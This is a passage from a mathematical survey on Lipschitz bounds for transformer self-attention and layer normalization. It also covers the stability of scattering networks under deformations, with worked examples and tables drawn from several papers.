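$$\frac{(Qx_i)\cdot(Kx_j)}{\sqrt k}=x_j^\top A\,x_i,\qquad A=\frac{K^\top Q}{\sqrt k},$$

where $Q$ and $K$ are learned matrices with $k$ rows. For each $i$, softmax turns the $n$ scores into positive weights $P_{i1},\dots,P_{in}$ that sum to 1. The output at position $i$ is the weighted average of the tokens, multiplied by a third learned matrix:

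$$f_i(x)=V\sum_{j=1}^n P_{ij}\,x_j.$$

The vectors $Qx_i$, $Kx_j$ and $Vx_j$ are called queries, keys and values. Most layers run several such "heads" in parallel, multiply the output of head $h$ by a matrix $W_h$ and sum the results. The layer's Lipschitz constant is then at most the sum of the heads' constants, each multiplied by $\|W_h\|$.

Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz, but the scores that enter it are products of two tokens, and the weights that leave it multiply the tokens again.

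### Two tokens with an unbounded slope

Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2021), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that dot-product self-attention has no global Lipschitz constant in any p-norm. Two tokens are enough to see why. Let each token be a single number, let the score be $a\,x_ix_j$ with $a>0$, and let $V=1$. If the second token is $t$, the first output is

$$f_1=(1-w)\,x_1+w\,t,\qquad w=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a x_1(t-x_1)}}.$$

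At $x_1=0$ both scores are 0, so $w=1/2$. The weight $w$ changes at the rate $at/4$ as $x_1$ moves away from 0, and this change multiplies $t$. The slope of the first output in the first token is therefore

$$\frac12+\frac{a t^2}{4}.$$

For $a=1$, the slope is 25.5 at $t=10$ and about 2,500 at $t=100$. It grows roughly as $t^2$ because the score and the average each contribute a factor of $t$.

Kim and colleagues' proof works the same way for any number of tokens. A token at zero gives every token weight $1/n$, and the slope of its output grows in proportion to the variance of the tokens, which has no upper limit. Adding offsets to the queries and keys does not change this.

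Dot-product attention is continuously differentiable, so it has a finite Lipschitz constant on any compact convex set. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers*, point out that the inputs of real transformers are always bounded, because there are only finitely many of them. Kim and colleagues caution that a finite constant can still be too large to be useful, and that each attention layer receives tokens from a different set, which depends on the weights of all the layers before it.

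### Bounds for tokens in a ball

Suppose every token has length at most $r$. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, bounded attention's constant on this set with the Jacobian rule. If each token $x_j$ moves by a small amount $h_j$, the output at position $i$ changes by approximately

$$V\Big[\sum_j P_{ij}h_j+\sum_j P_{ij}(x_j-m_i)\,(x_j^\top A\,h_i)+\sum_j P_{ij}(x_j-m_i)\,(h_j^\top A\,x_i)\Big],$$

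where $m_i=\sum_j P_{ij}x_j$ is the weighted average. The three sums describe the effect of the moving values, the moving query and the moving keys. Let $S=\|A\|r^2$, which is an upper limit on the size of any score. If the changes $h_j$ have a total L2 norm of 1, the sums have these L2 norms across all $n$ positions:

- The value term is at most $\sqrt n$, because a single token can receive nearly all the weight at every position and so move every output.
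- The query term is at most $S$, because the weighted covariance matrix of tokens in the ball has norm at most $r^2$.
- The key term is at most $S\sqrt n$, for both of these reasons.

Castin and colleagues combine the terms with the inequality $(a+b+c)^2\le3(a^2+b^2+c^2)$, which gives a Lipschitz constant of at most

$$\sqrt3\,\|V\|\sqrt{S^2(n+1)+n}.$$

Their theorem has $4n+1$ in place of $n+1$, and Meyer and colleagues repeat it in that form. The larger figure is still a valid bound, but the proof gives the smaller one. Adding the three norms directly gives a bound that is smaller again when $S$ and $n$ are large:

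$$\|V\|\,\big(\sqrt n+S+S\sqrt n\big).$$

Both formulas grow like $\sqrt n$ with the length of the sequence. For very long sequences, Castin and colleagues state a bound that does not depend on $n$. It treats the tokens as a probability distribution, so that adding more tokens only refines the distribution:

$$\|V\|\,(1+3S)\,e^{2S}.$$

To see the sizes involved, take a 224 × 224 image. Cutting it into 16 × 16 patches gives 196 tokens, and vision transformers often add one more for the classification, so $n=197$. With $\|V\|=1$, the bounds are:

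| $S$ | Bound from the proof of Castin and colleagues | Sum of the three terms | Bound without $n$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.4 | 29.1 | 29.6 |
| 2 | 54.5 | 44.1 | 382 |
| 5 | 124 | 89.2 | 352,000 |
| 96 | 2,340 | 1,460 | $7\times10^{85}$ |

The last row is the most realistic. Castin and colleagues measured a lower bound on $S$ in BERT and GPT-2 and found values of roughly 100 to 1,000. When $S$ is that large, the bound without $n$ is useless for any sequence that a computer could store. It is useful for small $S$, falling below the sum of the three terms at about 200 tokens for $S=1$ and about 16,000 for $S=2$.

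The bound without $n$ shows that lengthening a sequence cannot make attention arbitrarily sensitive while the tokens stay in the ball. Meyer and colleagues use this to prove that a transformer can take in only a limited amount of information from a prompt, however long the prompt is.

### How tight the bounds are

The growth with $\sqrt n$ is real. Suppose $A$ has a negative eigenvalue $-g$ with unit eigenvector $u$. Put one token at $ru$ and the other $n-1$ tokens at $-ru$. Each of the $n-1$ tokens has a score of $r^2g$ with the lone token and $-r^2g$ with every other, so the lone token receives the weight

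$$\frac{1}{1+(n-1)e^{-2r^2g}}$$

at each of their positions. If $r^2g=100$, this is practically 1 for any realistic $n$, and all $n-1$ outputs copy the lone token. With $V$ equal to the identity, moving that token by a small distance $\delta$ then moves each of those outputs by at least about $\delta$, and the whole output by at least about $\delta\sqrt{n-1}$. Castin and colleagues have a similar construction for positive eigenvalues.

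The dependence on $r$ is harder to determine. If all the tokens of a typical sequence are scaled up by the same factor, each output eventually copies a single token, and the slope settles at or below $\|V\|\sqrt n$, with no factor of $r^2$. The exceptions form a set of measure zero, but a Lipschitz constant has to cover them too, and they include Kim and colleagues' example of a token at zero, where the slope grows like $r^2$. When $n$ grows exponentially with $r^2$, Castin and colleagues found sequences with a slope proportional to $r^2\sqrt n$, so in that case the bound grows at the right rate in both $n$ and $r$.

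Castin and colleagues measured the norm of the attention layers' Jacobian in BERT and GPT-2 on ordinary text, using extracts of 2 to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and a news dataset. In BERT and in a GPT-2 with random weights, the norm grew roughly like $n^{1/4}$ with text length $n$, compared with $\sqrt n$ on sequences built to be difficult. Making an ordinary text four times as long therefore multiplied the norm by about 1.4. In the trained GPT-2, the norm could grow faster than $\sqrt n$, apparently because the size of the token vectors in that model changes with the length of the text.

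### Layer normalization

Layer normalization limits the size of the tokens that attention receives. For a token $x$ with $d$ entries, let $\mu$ be their mean and $\sigma^2$ their variance. The layer computes

$$\mathrm{LN}(x)=\frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\varepsilon}},$$

and then multiplies each entry by a learned gain and adds a learned offset. Without the gains and offsets, the result never has length above $\sqrt d$. Every attention layer then receives tokens from the same ball, whatever the earlier layers do, which removes one of Kim and colleagues' objections to relying on bounded inputs. They had considered passing the tokens through a sigmoid instead, but worried that its flat ends would stall training.

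The price is the slope of the normalization itself. The Jacobian of $\mathrm{LN}$ is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\varepsilon}}\left[I-\frac{1}{d}\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top-\frac{(x-\mu)(x-\mu)^\top}{d\,(\sigma^2+\varepsilon)}\right],$$

where $\mathbf 1$ is the vector of ones. The second term removes changes that shift all entries equally, and the third shrinks changes that only rescale the token. For $d\ge3$ some directions are left in which neither term has any effect, so the Jacobian's norm is exactly $1/\sqrt{\sigma^2+\varepsilon}$. Its largest value is $1/\sqrt\varepsilon$, for a token whose entries are all equal.

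With the common choice $\varepsilon=10^{-5}$, the slope is 1 for a token with standard deviation 1, about 10 for a standard deviation of 0.1, and 302 for a standard deviation of 0.001. The Lipschitz constant is 316. With $\varepsilon=10^{-12}$ it would be a million, and with $\varepsilon=0$ there would be no finite Lipschitz constant. Kim and colleagues proved a sup-norm bound of about $d/\sqrt\varepsilon$, which they describe as loose. For $d=768$ and $\varepsilon=10^{-5}$, this bound is 243,000.

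Normalization and attention can both be steep at the same input. Take $d=768$, $\varepsilon=10^{-5}$ and one head with $k=64$, and let $Q$ and $K$ have norm 1 and be aligned so that $\|A\|=1/8$. Then $S=768/8=96$. Let the first token have equal entries, so that normalization sends it to zero. Let normalization send half of the other 196 tokens to a point at distance $\sqrt{768}$ from zero, in the direction that $A$ stretches most, and the other half to the opposite point. By the variance argument, attention then has slope 95.5 in the first token, and normalization multiplies this by 316. If $V$ preserves lengths, the combined slope is about 30,000.

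No valid bound for this layer can be lower than that. The composition rule gives a bound of $316\times1{,}460$, or about 460,000, for one layer and about $10^{68}$ for twelve such layers in a row. Raising $\varepsilon$ to 1 would reduce the normalization's constant to 1 but also shrink every token with a variance well below 1 toward zero.

Many recent models use RMSNorm, which divides a token by its root mean square without subtracting the mean. Castin and colleagues observe that applying RMSNorm and then attention is the same as projecting each token onto the unit sphere and then applying attention with rescaled matrices. They suggest bounding the combination with attention's bound for $r=1$. That bound omits the slope of the projection, $1/\|x\|$, so it is valid only for tokens of norm at least 1.

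### Changing how attention computes its scores

Kim and colleagues replaced the dot product with a negative squared distance, $-\|Qx_i-Kx_j\|^2/\sqrt k$, and required $Q=K$. A token's score with itself is then 0, the highest possible, and a distant token receives exponentially little weight. In the example with two numbers, where the score is now $-(x_i-x_j)^2$, the slope of the first output in the first token is

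$$1-w+2u\,w(1-w),\qquad u=(t-x_1)^2,\quad w=\frac{1}{1+e^{u}}.$$

This never exceeds about 1.30, however large $t$ is. If $Q$ and $K$ differ, a token's score with itself can be low, and Kim and colleagues show that a global Lipschitz constant can again fail to exist.

Their L2 bound for the full layer, which multiplies each head's output by another matrix built from $Q$, grows like $\sqrt n\log n$. For $n=197$ and a single head with $k=64$ and weight matrices of norm 1, the bound is about 24, however large the input values are. In the sup norm, the bound grows only like $\log n$, and numerical searches for the steepest input found the same rate of growth.

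They measured the drop in performance by training small transformers, all with a fixed learning rate, to predict text one character at a time. The scores below are average losses on test data, so lower is better. "Contractive" means the network also divides each attention layer by its sup-norm bound.

| Attention | 2 layers | 8 layers | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product | 1.061 | 1.017 | 1.017 (8 layers) |
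| Squared distance, $Q=K$ | 1.168 | 1.024 | 1.008 (12 layers) |
| Squared distance, contractive | 1.246 | 1.079 | 1.029 (16 layers) |

The constrained models need more layers to reach a given loss. However, the dot-product models failed to train beyond 10 layers at this learning rate, while both alternatives trained stably with up to 18. The test was small and measured prediction quality and stability, but not robustness.

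A lighter change is to divide the scores by $k$ instead of $\sqrt k$. This reduces $a$ in the two-token example, but the slope still grows like $t^2$, so fixed rescaling only helps if something else keeps the tokens bounded. Castin and colleagues suggest dividing the output of attention by its Lipschitz bound on the ball, which is practical for vision transformers because $n$ is fixed. A model that must handle texts of any length would have to use the bound that doesn't depend on $n$, and for $S=96$ this would shrink the output to almost nothing.

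According to Brau and colleagues, LipsFormer, a 2023 vision transformer, uses scaled cosines of the angles between queries and keys as attention scores, normalizes by subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, and adds only a weighted share of each layer's output to that layer's input. Subtracting the mean is a projection and therefore nonexpansive. The cosines are bounded, but they depend on $x/\|x\|$, which is Lipschitz only with a positive $\varepsilon$ in the denominator. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) reports that the official code appears to set this $\varepsilon$ to 0, which may rule out any Lipschitz bound. Even with bounded scores, the values need a limit too, because the attention weights multiply them.

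Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, turn the variance that makes attention steep into an advantage. Their layer sets $V=A$ and subtracts the attention output from the token:

$$x\;\mapsto\;x-\eta\sum_j P_j\,Ax_j,$$

where the weights $P_j$ come from the scores $x\cdot Ax_j$. If the other tokens stay fixed, the Jacobian in $x$ is $I-\eta C$, where $C$ is the weighted covariance matrix of the vectors $Ax_j$. Its eigenvalues lie between 0 and $M^2$, where $M$ is the greatest length of any $Ax_j$. For $\eta\le2/M^2$, the eigenvalues of $I-\eta C$ therefore lie between −1 and 1, and the layer is nonexpansive in $x$.

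The step size depends on the bounded set and must be tiny when tokens are large. The layer moves a token by at most $\eta M\le2/M$, which is 0.02 for $M=100$. The Lipschitz bound of 1 covers only changes in the token $x$, but when an image changes, all of its tokens change. For changes in the other tokens, Furuya and colleagues prove only that some finite Lipschitz constant exists. They also prove that their networks can approximate any function with these two Lipschitz properties on a compact set, so the design adds no further limit on which functions can be approximated there.

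### Constraining the weights

Even nonexpansive blocks can add up to a large constant, because a transformer adds each block's output to its input. If the block has constant 1, the sum $x+\mathrm{block}(x)$ can have constant 2, which allows a factor of 4,096 after twelve blocks. Newhouse and colleagues instead use the weighted average

$$\frac{N-1}{N}\,x+\frac1N\,\mathrm{block}(x)$$

for a network with $N$ layers, which is nonexpansive if the block is. They also divide the scores by $k$, remove layer normalization, divide GELU by its largest slope, and cap the norm of every weight matrix after each training step.

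Computing the Lipschitz bound takes two passes through the network. The first starts from embeddings of bounded size and uses caps on the weight norms to limit the size of the tokens at each layer. The second uses these limits to bound the slope of each attention layer, then combines the results into a bound for the whole network.

They tested the method on next-token prediction with models of 145 million parameters:

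| Model | Cap on weight norms | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned baseline | none | none | 39.4% |
| LipsFormer | none | $10^{130}$ | 30.1% |
| Newhouse and colleagues | 1 | 10 | 21.2% |
| Newhouse and colleagues | 8 | $10^{110}$ | 36.5% |
| Newhouse and colleagues | 16 | $10^{264}$ | 39.5% |

Matching the baseline took four times as much training data and left the model without a meaningful Lipschitz bound. A much smaller model, with 2 million parameters and a bound below 2, reached 60% accuracy on Shakespeare's text. These bounds are not directly comparable with the L2 figures above because they use a different norm, the largest root mean square of any token's entries.

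The bound of $10^{264}$ is probably a poor guide to how the model behaves. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, its largest activation was 160, compared with 148,480 for the baseline, so its activations stayed far from the worst case the bound allows. A certificate cannot rely on this observation, because it comes from a sample. Newhouse and colleagues ran adversarial attacks only on fully connected image classifiers.

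There is also some evidence that steep layers are useful. *Vision Transformer Finetuning Benefits from Non-Smooth Components* (2026) applies the ball bound to each attention head and finds that less smooth parts of the network help a trained model adapt to a new task.

### Certified transformers

Furuya and colleagues cite several transformers with robustness certificates from 2023 to 2025, mostly for images. But as of October 2026, Brau and colleagues knew of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. They consider Lipschitz constraints on transformers better suited to stabilizing training, a view that fits the results of Kim and colleagues and of Newhouse and colleagues.

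Some certificates cover only part of a transformer. *WARP* (2026) corrects a language model's mistakes by changing an inner layer, and it guarantees a radius around each corrected example. The radius is the margin divided by twice a Lipschitz bound, which stays small because it involves only two weight matrices and one activation function. This radius applies to the representation inside the network, so a guarantee about the input would also require a bound for all the attention layers before that point.

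Another option is to drop attention. *LipNeXt* (2026) notes that attention "lacks straightforward Lipschitz control", though transformers would otherwise be the natural way to scale up certified image classifiers. Its model instead mixes information between positions by shifting channels sideways, which preserves the L2 norm exactly, and has scaled to more than a billion parameters.

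## Stability when the input is warped

Faces in photographs turn slightly, and people say the same word at different speeds. The standard model for such changes is a deformation, which moves each point $x$ of a signal by a displacement $\tau(x)$:

$$L_\tau f(x)=f(x-\tau(x)).$$

A constant $\tau$ gives a rigid shift. In one dimension, $\tau(x)=0.01x$ stretches the signal by 1%. The two most important numbers are the largest displacement, $\|\tau\|_\infty$, and the largest slope, $\|\nabla\tau\|_\infty$, which limits how much neighboring points move relative to each other. A rigid shift has slope 0 however far it moves the signal.

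A deformation with slope 1 or more can fold the signal over itself, so theorems usually require a slope of at most 1/2. For images, $\nabla\tau$ is a matrix, and the limit depends on how its size is measured. A spectral norm of at most 1/2 rules out folding. Wiatowski and Bölcskei measure size by the largest entry, and they correct the limit in Mallat's theorem from 1/2 to $1/(2d)$ in $d$ dimensions, which is 1/4 for images. A limit of 1/2 on the largest entry would allow all four entries to be 1/2. In that case $x-\tau(x)$ is constant along a diagonal line, so the deformation spreads a single value of $f$ over the whole line.

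### Why the Lipschitz constant is not enough

A small warp can change an image by a large amount in L2 norm. In a 224 × 224 image of alternating black and white vertical stripes, each one pixel wide, a sideways shift of one pixel swaps black and white. Every pixel changes by 1, so the L2 distance is 224, the largest possible between two images of this size with pixel values from 0 to 1. A 1% stretch that holds the left edge in place has the same effect around column 100, where the displacement reaches one pixel. For an extractor with Lipschitz constant 1, the guarantee is only that the features move by at most 224, which is true for any two such images.

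Extractors with the same Lipschitz constant can also respond to a warp very differently. A rigid shift changes only the phases of a signal's Fourier transform, so the magnitudes $|\hat f|$ stay the same. As features, these magnitudes are also nonexpansive, by Parseval's formula, but Mallat shows that they are unstable under stretching. Let $f$ be a tone at 1,000 Hz that fades in and out over about a second, so that nearly all its energy lies in a band a few hertz wide. A 1% stretch lowers every frequency by 1%, so the tone moves to 990 Hz. The old and new spectra barely overlap, so the features move by about $\sqrt2\,\|f\|$, roughly the most that nonnegative features of this energy can move.

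The same stretch moves a tone at 100 Hz by 1 Hz and a tone at 10,000 Hz by 100 Hz. If a network splits sound into channels that are all 5 Hz wide, the channel centered at 1,000 Hz covers 997.5 to 1,002.5 Hz, and a 1,000 Hz tone falls outside it after moving to 990 Hz. If each channel's width is instead 10% of its center frequency, that channel covers 950 to 1,050 Hz and the tone stays inside. The channel centered at 10,000 Hz is then 1,000 Hz wide, so a tone at its center also stays inside after moving by 100 Hz. Wavelets are stretched copies of one another, so their widths are proportional to their center frequencies. The scattering network uses them for this reason.

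### Bounding the change in the input

The simplest stability proof hardly looks at the network. If $\Phi$ is nonexpansive, then

$$\|\Phi(L_\tau f)-\Phi(f)\|\le\|L_\tau f-f\|,$$

so it is enough to show that the warp changes the signal itself only a little. Wiatowski and Bölcskei call this approach decoupling. It works for any Lipschitz map, with the right-hand side multiplied by the map's constant.

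To bound the change in the signal, slide each point gradually from $x$ to $x-\tau(x)$ and add up the changes along the way:

$$f(x-\tau(x))-f(x)=-\int_0^1\tau(x)\cdot\nabla f\big(x-t\,\tau(x)\big)\,dt.$$

The displacement is at most $\|\tau\|_\infty$. Evaluating the gradient at the moved points can increase its L2 norm, because the deformation may enlarge regions where the gradient is steep. In two dimensions and with slope at most 1/2, this factor is at most 2. The result is a bound that *The Stability Landscape in Wave-Packet Scattering* quotes from work by Michael Koller and colleagues in 2018:

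$$\|L_\tau f-f\|\le2\,\|\tau\|_\infty\|\nabla f\|.$$

It applies to every image whose gradient has finite energy. Wiatowski and Bölcskei assume instead that the signal is band-limited, meaning that it contains no frequencies above some limit $R$. Their bound is

$$\|\Phi(L_\tau f)-\Phi(f)\|\le C\,R\,\|\tau\|_\infty\|f\|,$$

where $C$ does not depend on the network. For images this follows from the gradient bound with $C=4\pi$, since a signal with no frequencies above $R$ has $\|\nabla f\|\le2\pi R\|f\|$. Their theorem also allows the signal's phase to vary from point to point, at a cost proportional to the largest phase change.

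These bounds are useful only for smooth signals. The one-pixel stripes have $R=1/2$ cycle per pixel, so the bound is $2\pi\|\tau\|_\infty\|f\|$. The warped image has norm at most $2\|f\|$, so the triangle inequality alone gives a bound of $3\|f\|$, which is tighter once the displacement exceeds about half a pixel. Wiatowski and Bölcskei acknowledge that a large bandwidth makes their result effectively void, and that natural images often have a large bandwidth because of sharp edges.

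A perfectly sharp edge has no upper frequency limit, and its gradient has infinite energy. Moving an edge of length $\ell$ and height $h$ by a distance $t$ changes the image by $h$ on an area $\ell t$, which gives an L2 distance of $h\sqrt{\ell t}$. The decoupling argument still works, but it gives a Hölder bound with exponent 1/2, so making the displacement 100 times smaller makes the bound only 10 times smaller. *The Stability Landscape* proves a guarantee for much less smooth images too, requiring only that the energy stay finite when weighted by some positive power of the logarithm of the frequency, although the bound then shrinks extremely slowly as the displacement goes to zero.

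Decoupling does not explain what the network contributes to stability. The bound holds equally for the identity map, which outputs the image unchanged, and for the Fourier magnitudes, which respond strongly to stretching. It also grows with the size of a rigid shift, although a good extractor should respond very little to one.

Pooling can reduce the response to shifts. Suppose layer $n$ shrinks its signals by a factor $S_n$, and suppose that each output filter has gain at most $K/|\omega|$ at frequency $\omega$. Wiatowski and Bölcskei prove that shifting the input by $t$ changes the outputs of layer $n$ by at most

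$$\frac{2\pi K|t|}{S_1S_2\cdots S_n}\,\|f\|.$$

Pooling that halves the signals in each of five layers divides the bound by 32. Without pooling, the features shift along with the input, however deep the network is. The result covers only rigid shifts, and the early layers remain more sensitive to them than the late ones.

### Mallat's theorem

Mallat proved a bound that does use the structure of the network. Let $S_J$ be a scattering network that averages its outputs over a window of width $2^J$. For twice differentiable deformations with slope at most 1/2,

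$$\|S_J(L_\tau f)-S_J(f)\|\le C\,K(\tau)\sum_{n=0}^{\infty}\|U_nf\|,$$

where $U_nf$ is the collection of signals inside the network after $n$ rounds of wavelets and moduli. The cost of the deformation is

$$K(\tau)=2^{-J}\|\tau\|_\infty+\|\nabla\tau\|_\infty\max\!\Big(\log\frac{\|\Delta\tau\|_\infty}{\|\nabla\tau\|_\infty},\,1\Big)+\|H\tau\|_\infty.$$

- The term $2^{-J}\|\tau\|_\infty$ is the cost of moving the signal. It compares the largest displacement with the width of the averaging window, so a wider window makes it smaller.
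- The middle term is the cost of stretching. $\|\Delta\tau\|_\infty$ is the largest difference between the displacements of any two points. Dividing it by the slope gives the shortest distance over which the displacement could vary that much. The logarithm makes this factor grow slowly: a distance of 1,000 units gives 6.9.
- The last term, $\|H\tau\|_\infty$, is the largest second derivative of the displacement. It is zero for a uniform stretch and large when the amount of stretching changes abruptly.

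For example, stretching a one-second recording with frequencies up to 1,000 Hz by 1% displaces it by at most 0.01 seconds, if we ignore what happens beyond its ends. With a one-second window and time measured in seconds, the deformation factor in Mallat's bound is $0.01+0.01+0=0.02$. The decoupling bound for the same stretch is about $2\pi\times1{,}000\times0.01\,\|f\|$, or $63\,\|f\|$, although the features cannot change by much more than $2\|f\|$. Mallat's deformation factor does not include the frequency limit $R$. However, his theorem establishes only that some constant $C$ exists, so it does not give a number that one could compare with a classifier's margin.

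For uniform stretches, the dependence on the slope cannot be improved. In one dimension, stretching a signal $f$ by a small factor $s$ increases its norm by about $s\|f\|/2$. Mallat's network preserves norms, so its features must change by at least that much.

#### Swapping the warp with the filters

The proof compares two orders of operation: warping the signal and then filtering it, or filtering it and then warping the result. The difference between the two results is the commutator,

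$$[W,L_\tau]f=W(L_\tau f)-L_\tau(Wf),$$

where $W$ applies all the filters of one layer. For a rigid shift, the commutator is zero because convolution treats every position alike. For a uniform stretch, warping first has the same effect as using a slightly rescaled filter and warping afterwards. Rescaling a wavelet by 1% changes its gain curve by about the same small amount in every frequency band. Rescaling a filter that is 5 Hz wide and centered at 1,000 Hz moves it by 10 Hz, so it no longer responds to the same frequencies.

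Mallat uses the commutator to move the warp through the network from the input to the output. The change in the features splits into two parts:

$$S_J(L_\tau f)-S_J(f)=\underbrace{\big[L_\tau S_J(f)-S_J(f)\big]}_{\text{warping the features}}+\underbrace{\big[S_J(L_\tau f)-L_\tau S_J(f)\big]}_{\text{swapping the order}}.$$

Warping the features changes them little because the network has already smoothed them over a window of width $2^J$, which gives the term $2^{-J}\|\tau\|_\infty$. The rest of the error comes from the filters in each layer, since the modulus acts on each value separately and so commutes exactly with the warp. Layer $n+1$ adds an error of at most the norm of the filters' commutator with the warp times $\|U_nf\|$. Later layers do not enlarge this error because they are nonexpansive. Adding up the layers gives the sum in the theorem. Most of the proof consists of bounding the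 wavelet commutator by the last two terms of $K(\tau)$.

If the displacement is small compared with the window, the warping changes the features predictably. Mallat shows that subtracting a correction based on the features' gradients reduces the displacement term from $2^{-J}\|\tau\|_\infty$ to its square, from 0.01 to 0.0001 in the example above. One can then estimate the displacement by solving linear equations at each point, for instance to measure motion between two video frames.

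#### The condition on the input

Mallat's theorem requires the sum $\sum_n\|U_nf\|$ to be finite. The energies $\|U_nf\|^2$ never increase with depth, but they can fall so slowly that the sum diverges. Mallat observed exponential decay in experiments but did not characterize the signals that satisfy this condition, and Wiatowski and Bölcskei thought it would be hard to verify analytically.

For one-dimensional signals, Nicola and Trapasso (2022), in *Stability of the scattering transform for deformations with minimal regularity*, use results on energy decay to show that slight smoothness is enough to meet the condition. Smoothness is again measured by weighting the energy with a power of the logarithm of the frequency. If the signal has no frequencies above $R$ and the wavelets satisfy a further condition, the sum grows no faster than $\log^{\beta}(e+R)$ for any $\beta>1$. With $\beta$ close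 to 1, raising $R$ from 1,000 to 10,000 increases this bound by about a third but multiplies the decoupling bound by ten.

The condition is not needed if the network has finitely many layers. Each $\|U_nf\|$ is at most $\|f\|$, so with $m$ layers of outputs the bound is $C\,m\,K(\tau)\,\|f\|$ for every signal of finite energy. Mallat uses $m=4$ for audio and images because longer paths carry negligible energy in these signals.

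### Rough deformations

Mallat's bound includes the deformation's second derivative, so his theorem doesn't cover deformations whose slope jumps. Nicola and Trapasso asked how smooth a deformation has to be for stability to hold. They use Hölder classes, which measure smoothness between whole numbers of derivatives. For $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, a deformation $\tau$ belongs to $C^\alpha$ if it is bounded and the displacements of any two points at distance $r$ differ by at most a constant times $r^\alpha$. It belongs to $C^{1+\alpha}$ if it also has a bounded derivative that satisfies this condition.

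Stability holds for deformations $\tau$ in every regularity class above $C^1$. Nicola and Trapasso follow Mallat's proof but replace the second-derivative term with the Hölder constant of $\nabla\tau$ and keep the other two terms.

Below $C^1$ there are counterexamples. Start with a suitable signal $f$ and a smooth displacement $\tau$ with slope at most 1/2, and compress both by a factor of $2^n$:

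$$f_n(x)=2^{n/2}f(2^nx),\qquad \tau_n(x)=2^{-n}\tau(2^nx).$$

The signals all have the same energy. After ten steps, the largest displacement is 1,024 times smaller and the Hölder constant for $\alpha=1/2$ is 32 times smaller. But the slope stays the same, because compression shrinks the displacement and speeds up its variation by the same factor. Nicola and Trapasso prove that the distance between the features of $f_n$ and $L_{\tau_n}f_n$ stays above a fixed positive number for every $n$ and every window. If a bound based on the $C^\alpha$ size of the deformation held, this distance would go to zero.

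Although each of these deformations is smooth, they cause instability because a warp can be tiny by the chosen measure of size and still have a large slope. The decoupling bound still applies to any fixed signal whose gradient has finite energy, but it weakens along the sequence as $f_n$ acquires higher frequencies.

The borderline case is a bound that uses only $\|\tau\|_\infty$ and $\|\nabla\tau\|_\infty$. Changing the unit of length changes the logarithm and the second derivative in Mallat's cost, but not $2^{-J}\|\tau\|_\infty$ or $\|\nabla\tau\|_\infty$. Nicola and Trapasso therefore expect the natural bound to be

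$$C\,\big(2^{-J}\|\tau\|_\infty+\|\nabla\tau\|_\infty\big)\,\|f\|,$$

but they left it unproved. For band-limited signals in one dimension they came close, with an extra factor of $(1+2^JR)^\varepsilon$ on the slope term and a logarithmic factor on the displacement term. Here $\varepsilon$ can be any positive number, and the constant $C$ depends on it.

### Thin frequency channels

In two dimensions, a wave has a direction as well as a frequency, so a filter selects a region of the frequency plane. Many filter systems for images use thinner regions than wavelets do, which lets them separate directions more finely. *The Stability Landscape* determines how much this reduces stability. It covers filters whose regions, at distance $2^j$ from the origin of the frequency plane, are about $2^{\alpha j}$ long in the radial direction and about $2^{\beta j}$ wide across it, with $0\le\beta\le\alpha\le1$.

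Rotating an image by a small angle $\theta$, in radians, moves a wave of frequency $2^j$ sideways by about $\theta\,2^j$ in the frequency plane. The wave leaves its channel when this distance reaches the channel's width, which happens at

$$\theta\approx2^{-(1-\beta)j}.$$

For $\beta<1$, this angle shrinks to zero as the frequency grows. The channel that responded to the wave before the rotation no longer responds after it, so an arbitrarily small deformation changes the features by a fixed amount. This instability already occurs in the first layer. The linear filters have it too, so the modulus does not cause it.

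The paper measures the smoothness of the input with Sobolev norms. The $H^s$ norm weights the energy at frequency $\omega$ by $(1+|\omega|^2)^s$. For $s=0$ it is the L2 norm, and for $s=1$ it is finite exactly when both the signal and its gradient have finite energy. A wave packet with L2 norm 1 and frequency $2^j$ has an $H^s$ norm of about $2^{sj}$. A Lipschitz bound in terms of this norm would require

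$$\text{a fixed positive number}\;\le\;C\cdot2^{-(1-\beta)j}\cdot2^{sj}\quad\text{for all large } j,$$

where the middle factor is the size of the deformation. If $s<1-\beta$, the right-hand side tends to zero, so no such bound can exist. At $s=1-\beta$, *The Stability Landscape* proves that one does exist for sufficiently smooth filters:

$$\|S(L_\tau f)-S(f)\|\le C\,\big(\|\tau\|_\infty+\|\nabla\tau\|_\infty\big)\,\|f\|_{H^{1-\beta}}.$$

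The threshold is therefore exactly $H^{1-\beta}$. The table shows what this means for some common systems at frequency 1,024, up to constant factors:

| Filters | Channel length × width | Rotation that empties a channel | Smoothness needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wavelets ($\alpha=\beta=1$) | 1,024 × 1,024 | about 57° | Mallat's condition |
| Curvelets ($\alpha=1$, $\beta=1/2$) | 1,024 × 32 | about 1.8° | $H^{1/2}$ |
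| Wave atoms ($\alpha=\beta=1/2$) | 32 × 32 | about 1.8° | $H^{1/2}$ |
| Gabor filters ($\alpha=\beta=0$) | 1 × 1 | about 0.06° | $H^1$ |

Curvelets are good at representing curved edges, but an image with a perfectly sharp edge belongs to $H^s$ only for $s<1/2$, so it just misses the threshold. A blurred edge satisfies the condition, and its norm grows slowly as the edge gets sharper.

The proof again swaps the order of the warp and the filters, which introduces a factor of $2^{(1-\beta)j}$ at frequency $2^j$. The condition on deeper layers is easier to check than in Mallat's theorem. For $s>0$, the $H^s$ norm of the signals inside the network shrinks by at least a fixed factor in each layer, because the modulus moves energy to lower frequencies. The sum over layers is therefore bounded by a geometric series, and the only signal norm in the final bound is that of the input.

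How much the structural bound improves on decoupling depends on $\beta$. For an input in $H^{1/2}$, decoupling gives a bound proportional to the square root of the displacement. With $\beta=1/2$, the structural bound is proportional to the deformation, so making the deformation 100 times smaller reduces the bound 100-fold instead of 10-fold. For Gabor filters, both arguments need the input to be in $H^1$, so using the network's structure does not lower the smoothness requirement.

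### Filters tied to a grid

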